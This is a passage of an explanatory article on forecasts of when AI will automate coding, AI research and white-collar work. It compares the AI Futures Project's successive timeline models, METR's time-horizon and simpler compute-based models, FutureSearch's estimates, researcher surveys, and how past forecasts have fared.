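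Even so, new firms would need time to affect total employment. Suppose they took 5% of a market from older companies each year and needed a fifth as many people for the same output. If demand stayed constant, employment would fall by 4% of its original level each year. The decline would be faster if established firms copied them to survive, and slower in fields such as banking and medicine, where a new company may need years to win licences and customers' trust.

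## Forecasting models and how forecasters have done

Employment figures lag behind AI's abilities, so they are a poor guide to when AI will be able to do a whole job. Forecasters try to estimate that date directly by extending trends in AI's abilities to the level they think the job requires. The best-known forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a research group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Eli Lifland. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding at a leading AI company and then becomes superintelligent, both in 2027.

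### What the forecasts are about

The group has changed its headline milestone twice, so its dates are easy to mix up.

| Milestone | What AI must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Using 5% of an AI company's computing power, run 30 agents for every human research engineer, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer |
| Automated Coder | Contribute so much that the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
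| Superhuman AI Researcher | Replace all the company's human researchers, including the people who choose the experiments |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The superhuman coder is a much harder milestone than the Automated Coder. It would do about 900 times as much coding as the whole team could if every member were as good as its best engineer. An Automated Coder only has to keep the coding going as fast as the engineers could without AI. Both coding milestones concern AI companies, and neither includes deciding what to build. The TED-AI milestone covers other white-collar work.

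### From a time horizon to a date

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) presents the first model, which forecasts the arrival of the superhuman coder. The model starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes on METR's tasks, and uses a doubling time of 4.5 months, between METR's long-run trend of about seven months and its faster recent trend.

Next they had to decide how long a horizon would be enough. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of working time, while Lifland chose 10 years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. The 10 years partly allows for the gap between benchmarks and real work, since their estimate for real tasks, timed with the best engineers, was six months.

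They also had to decide whether each doubling would take as long as the last. Lifland gave a 45% chance that doublings would get shorter, 45% that they would stay the same and 10% that they would get longer. One argument for shorter doublings is that a person who can manage a one-month project needs to learn little more to manage a two-month one. Kokotajlo adds that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so if such an AI is possible, doublings must eventually get shorter. The first argument may not apply to AI, which has so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

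If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before and the first takes *d* months, then:

time for *n* doublings = *d* · (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

The total never exceeds 10*d*, however large *n* becomes. If *d* is 4.5 months and the rule applies from March 2025, as in the table, the horizon would become infinite within 45 months, by December 2028. The table leaves out the model's later adjustments.

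| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Date if doublings stay at 4.5 months | Date if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

Changing this one assumption moves the date for Lifland's requirement by three years. Requiring 10 years instead of six weeks adds 28 months if the doubling time stays constant, but only eight months if it shortens.

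The model then added about four months for AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better AI in-house than the public does. Finally, it accounted for AI speeding up AI research. If AI makes research twice as fast, a year's progress at the old rate takes six months.

An error in the code made this feedback too strong, which made the model's median about nine months too early. Lifland and Jurkovic later gave an example in which AI makes research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder arrives. Halfway there, the speedup should have been 1.87 times, but the code produced 3.06.

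### Longer dates in 2025, shorter ones in 2026

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early to mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

These are the forecasters' overall judgments, which can differ from their models' outputs. Lifland's median in April 2025 was later than the model's because he correctly expected the model to contain mistakes.

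The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the first version in December 2025. With Lifland's median settings and horizon doublings that get faster over time, the forecast for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. Weaker feedback from AI research accounted for about two of the five years, partly because the old model had ignored that software improvements get harder to find. New estimates for the horizon trend, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the computing power that experiments need each added about a year. The group said improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence had, so the later dates don't mainly reflect a slowdown in AI.

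Kokotajlo also ran the new model with a constant doubling time, and his date for the Automated Coder became five years later, 2034. Using METR's faster recent trend of about four months per doubling brought the date forward to 2030.

Several newspapers exaggerated the delay by comparing 2027, which had been the group's most likely single year, with its new medians. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes well before the median. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which the group means TED-AI, moved from 2028 to December 2030.

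The forecast dates moved earlier again about three months after the new model came out. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives four reasons: METR's new task suite, results for newly tested models, a shorter estimate of the doubling time, and Kokotajlo's decision to lower the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that decision alone brings the date forward by about six months. Doubling at that constant rate from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes would still not reach a working year until late 2029, so a median of mid-2028 depends on doublings getting shorter or on AI speeding up research.

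Lifland's forecast remained two years later than Kokotajlo's. Apart from the differences in their settings, the AI Futures Project attributes most of the gap to intuition. Recent progress in coding agents makes 2027 or 2028 feel right to Kokotajlo, while Lifland feels it will take longer.

### Uplift instead of horizons

By August the forecasters had found a starting point they preferred. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would do. They turned to uplift, here the number of times faster that engineers at AI companies work with AI. If the part of uplift above 1 doubles every *d* months, then:

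months to Automated Coder = *d* · log₂((final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a final uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028. If present uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value, the date would be spring 2030, so even a large disagreement about how much AI helps today changes the forecast by only about two years.

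The doubling time is a weaker point. It relies heavily on surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported that their uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, those answers imply a doubling every two months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues. A constant bias in the answers would barely affect the estimate, but growing enthusiasm for AI would be indistinguishable from growing uplift.

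Kokotajlo found it striking that models based on horizons, uplift and AI companies' revenue all gave him nearly the same date. But he chose the settings for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted what they already believed.

### The November revision

The largest recent change in forecasts followed METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of one before 2029. Because a Superhuman AI Researcher must also qualify as an Automated Coder, the new forecast implies that AI will automate coding by then too. The group also gives a 35–65% chance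 that TED-AI, and with it the ability to automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

They estimate that AI has made Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. This roughly matches METR's figures, since 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72, which brings the total to 1.72. In August, the chance of an effect this large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

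| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date deserves the least trust. When an event occurs that a model gave a very low probability, the few simulations that match it may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model and reached no firm conclusion, yet the February date depends on the model's structure being sound. The simpler methods avoid this problem, but they still rely on short trends and mostly on one company.

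The 1.7 figure is also uncertain, and would be about 1.4 if AI directly caused only 44% of the acceleration, as Tadepalli's argument about computing power suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

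### METR's simpler model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tests how much of this depends on the AI Futures Model's complexity. Thomas Kwa built the simpler model in about 15 hours, with 8 adjustable parameters instead of 33. He left out time horizons because changing how quickly their doublings get easier, a single parameter in the larger model, could move its forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

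In Kwa's model, the share of AI research that AI can do, *f*, depends on effective compute, *E*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms:

*f* = 1 / (1 + (*E*₅₀/*E*)^*v*)

Here *E*₅₀ is the level at which AI can do half the work, and *v* sets how quickly automation rises with extra compute. The share of work AI can do, *f*, follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of *E*, so it approaches 100% without reaching it. People do only the work AI cannot, so the same research labour gets 1/(1 − *f*) times as much done.

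A calculation using the middle of Kwa's ranges shows where the date comes from. If AI could do 37.5% of the work in January 2026, and going from 50% to 73% takes 17 times as much effective compute, then reaching 99% takes about 2 million times the January 2026 amount. Effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year, and at that rate AI would reach 99% in late 2031. The full model includes faster research but also slower growth in computing power after 2029, and its median is in 2032.

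The least certain number is again the one that links better models to more automated work. Varying it across Kwa's range gives dates from early 2029 to mid-2034 in the same constant-rate calculation. Kwa calls his values educated guesses and doubts that anyone could test the model on past data, because AI automated so little research before 2025. Still, he deliberately excluded several things that would bring the date forward, including full automation and doubling times that get shorter. The median is in 2032 even so, which shows that a forecast of this decade or early next requires computing power and algorithms to keep improving quickly, but not an explosive feedback loop.

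### Why FutureSearch expected a longer wait

Professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch, who worked on the April 2025 forecast, gave a median of 2033 for the superhuman coder, with an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050. Their reasons are clearest in the forecast's second method, which started with the date when AI would saturate RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research problems, and added the time needed to overcome all the difficulties RE-Bench leaves out. The table gives median estimates in months, at the pace of progress in 2024.

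| What AI still has to master | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 13 |
| Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague requests with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The specialised work of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 7 | 6 | 14 |
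| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 15 |

FutureSearch expected AI to master long tasks sooner than the other two did. Its date was still later because its other rows add up to about five years, compared with two for Lifland. METR's chart, which is based mostly on clean tasks, would not show this disagreement.

Later evidence gives FutureSearch some support. OpenAI's agents do worst on production code, and real requests fail for reasons that clean benchmarks exclude. Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstates by more than a hundredfold the length of real research tasks that agents can do at 80% reliability. Lifland had already allowed for a twentyfold gap when converting from real work to METR's tasks, so the unexpected part may be closer to fivefold. But AI already appears to be speeding up research at Anthropic, which counts against FutureSearch because it would shorten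 the time needed to close these gaps.

Other forecasters expect even slower progress. Six months after *AI 2027* came out, FutureSearch (2025) pointed to the much longer timeline of Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. When asked about the bottlenecks, Karpathy answered, "Actually making it work." His answer fairly describes the difference between a demonstration and a product, but it doesn't help estimate how long the work will take.

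### Surveys and forecasting panels

Surveys of AI researchers have produced much later dates, which depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. Machines that did every task better than people could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that most respondents had not worked out a consistent forecast.

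As of December 2025, combined forecasts from the forecasting site Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%. These forecasts are more recent than the survey, but they predate the new coding agents of 2026 and METR's investigation at Anthropic.

Individual forecasters had moved even further. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2070 in 2018, 2030 by late 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2035 by mid-2024. Lifland had originally discounted early dates because he thought people who choose to work on AI tend to expect AGI soon.

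### How past forecasts turned out

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and in March Cotra published a post titled *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in May. If the horizon has doubled every 3.6 months since then, it is now about 60 hours, two and a half times the forecast. The error is smaller when measured in time, because at that rate the horizon would have passed 24 hours in July, only five months early.

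Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, from October 2026, scored 18 months of forecasts. Members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

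*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and an August review put it at 70–90%. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

### Whether slow forecasters will be slow again

It seems reasonable to move current forecasts of benchmark scores earlier, though not necessarily other forecasts. Forecasters have repeatedly missed on these scores, usually by predicting slower progress than occurred, and companies still train their models hard for whatever people measure.

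It is much less reasonable for jobs. Todd's questions were mostly about benchmarks and revenue, which can grow very quickly while most work stays the same. Revenue of $100 billion is about a thousandth of world output. In Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025), editor Timothy B. Lee gave an 80% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic would both meet their 2026 revenue goals, which totaled $45 billion. At July's rate, the companies would earn more than that in the second half of the year. But the same article forecast only modest effects on the wider economy, and total employment in exposed occupations has so far been consistent with that.

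The misses are also not fully independent, because they all come from the same 18 months, when coding agents and reinforcement learning improved unusually fast. A forecaster who failed to foresee that improvement would have been wrong about mathematics scores, coding scores and revenue together. Ten such misses are weaker evidence of a lasting bias among forecasters than ten misses spread over several decades would be.

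Some evidence extends beyond revenue and individual tests. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, as Mowshowitz notes, and METR's investigators had not expected much acceleration either. In August, the AI Futures Project judged AI's contribution to research to be well behind the pace of *AI 2027*. By November, relying on METR's report, it put AI's effect five months ahead of the scenario. These forecasts were strikingly low about AI's effect on useful work, though METR measured progress largely through a benchmark index. The reversal within three months also shows how poorly anyone can measure this effect.

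Forecasters also learn from their mistakes, and sometimes overcorrect. One who has fully corrected for past errors is as likely to overestimate the speed of progress next time as to underestimate it. The 2023 survey respondents have had no chance to correct their answers, so their dates are probably too late. Lifland has just moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027, largely because of one report, so his old errors are no longer a reason to move it further.

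Few forecasts about white-collar work as a whole have come due, so there is hardly any record to learn from. Suleyman's deadline in August 2027 and the AI Futures Project's forecast for the end of that year will be among the first tests.
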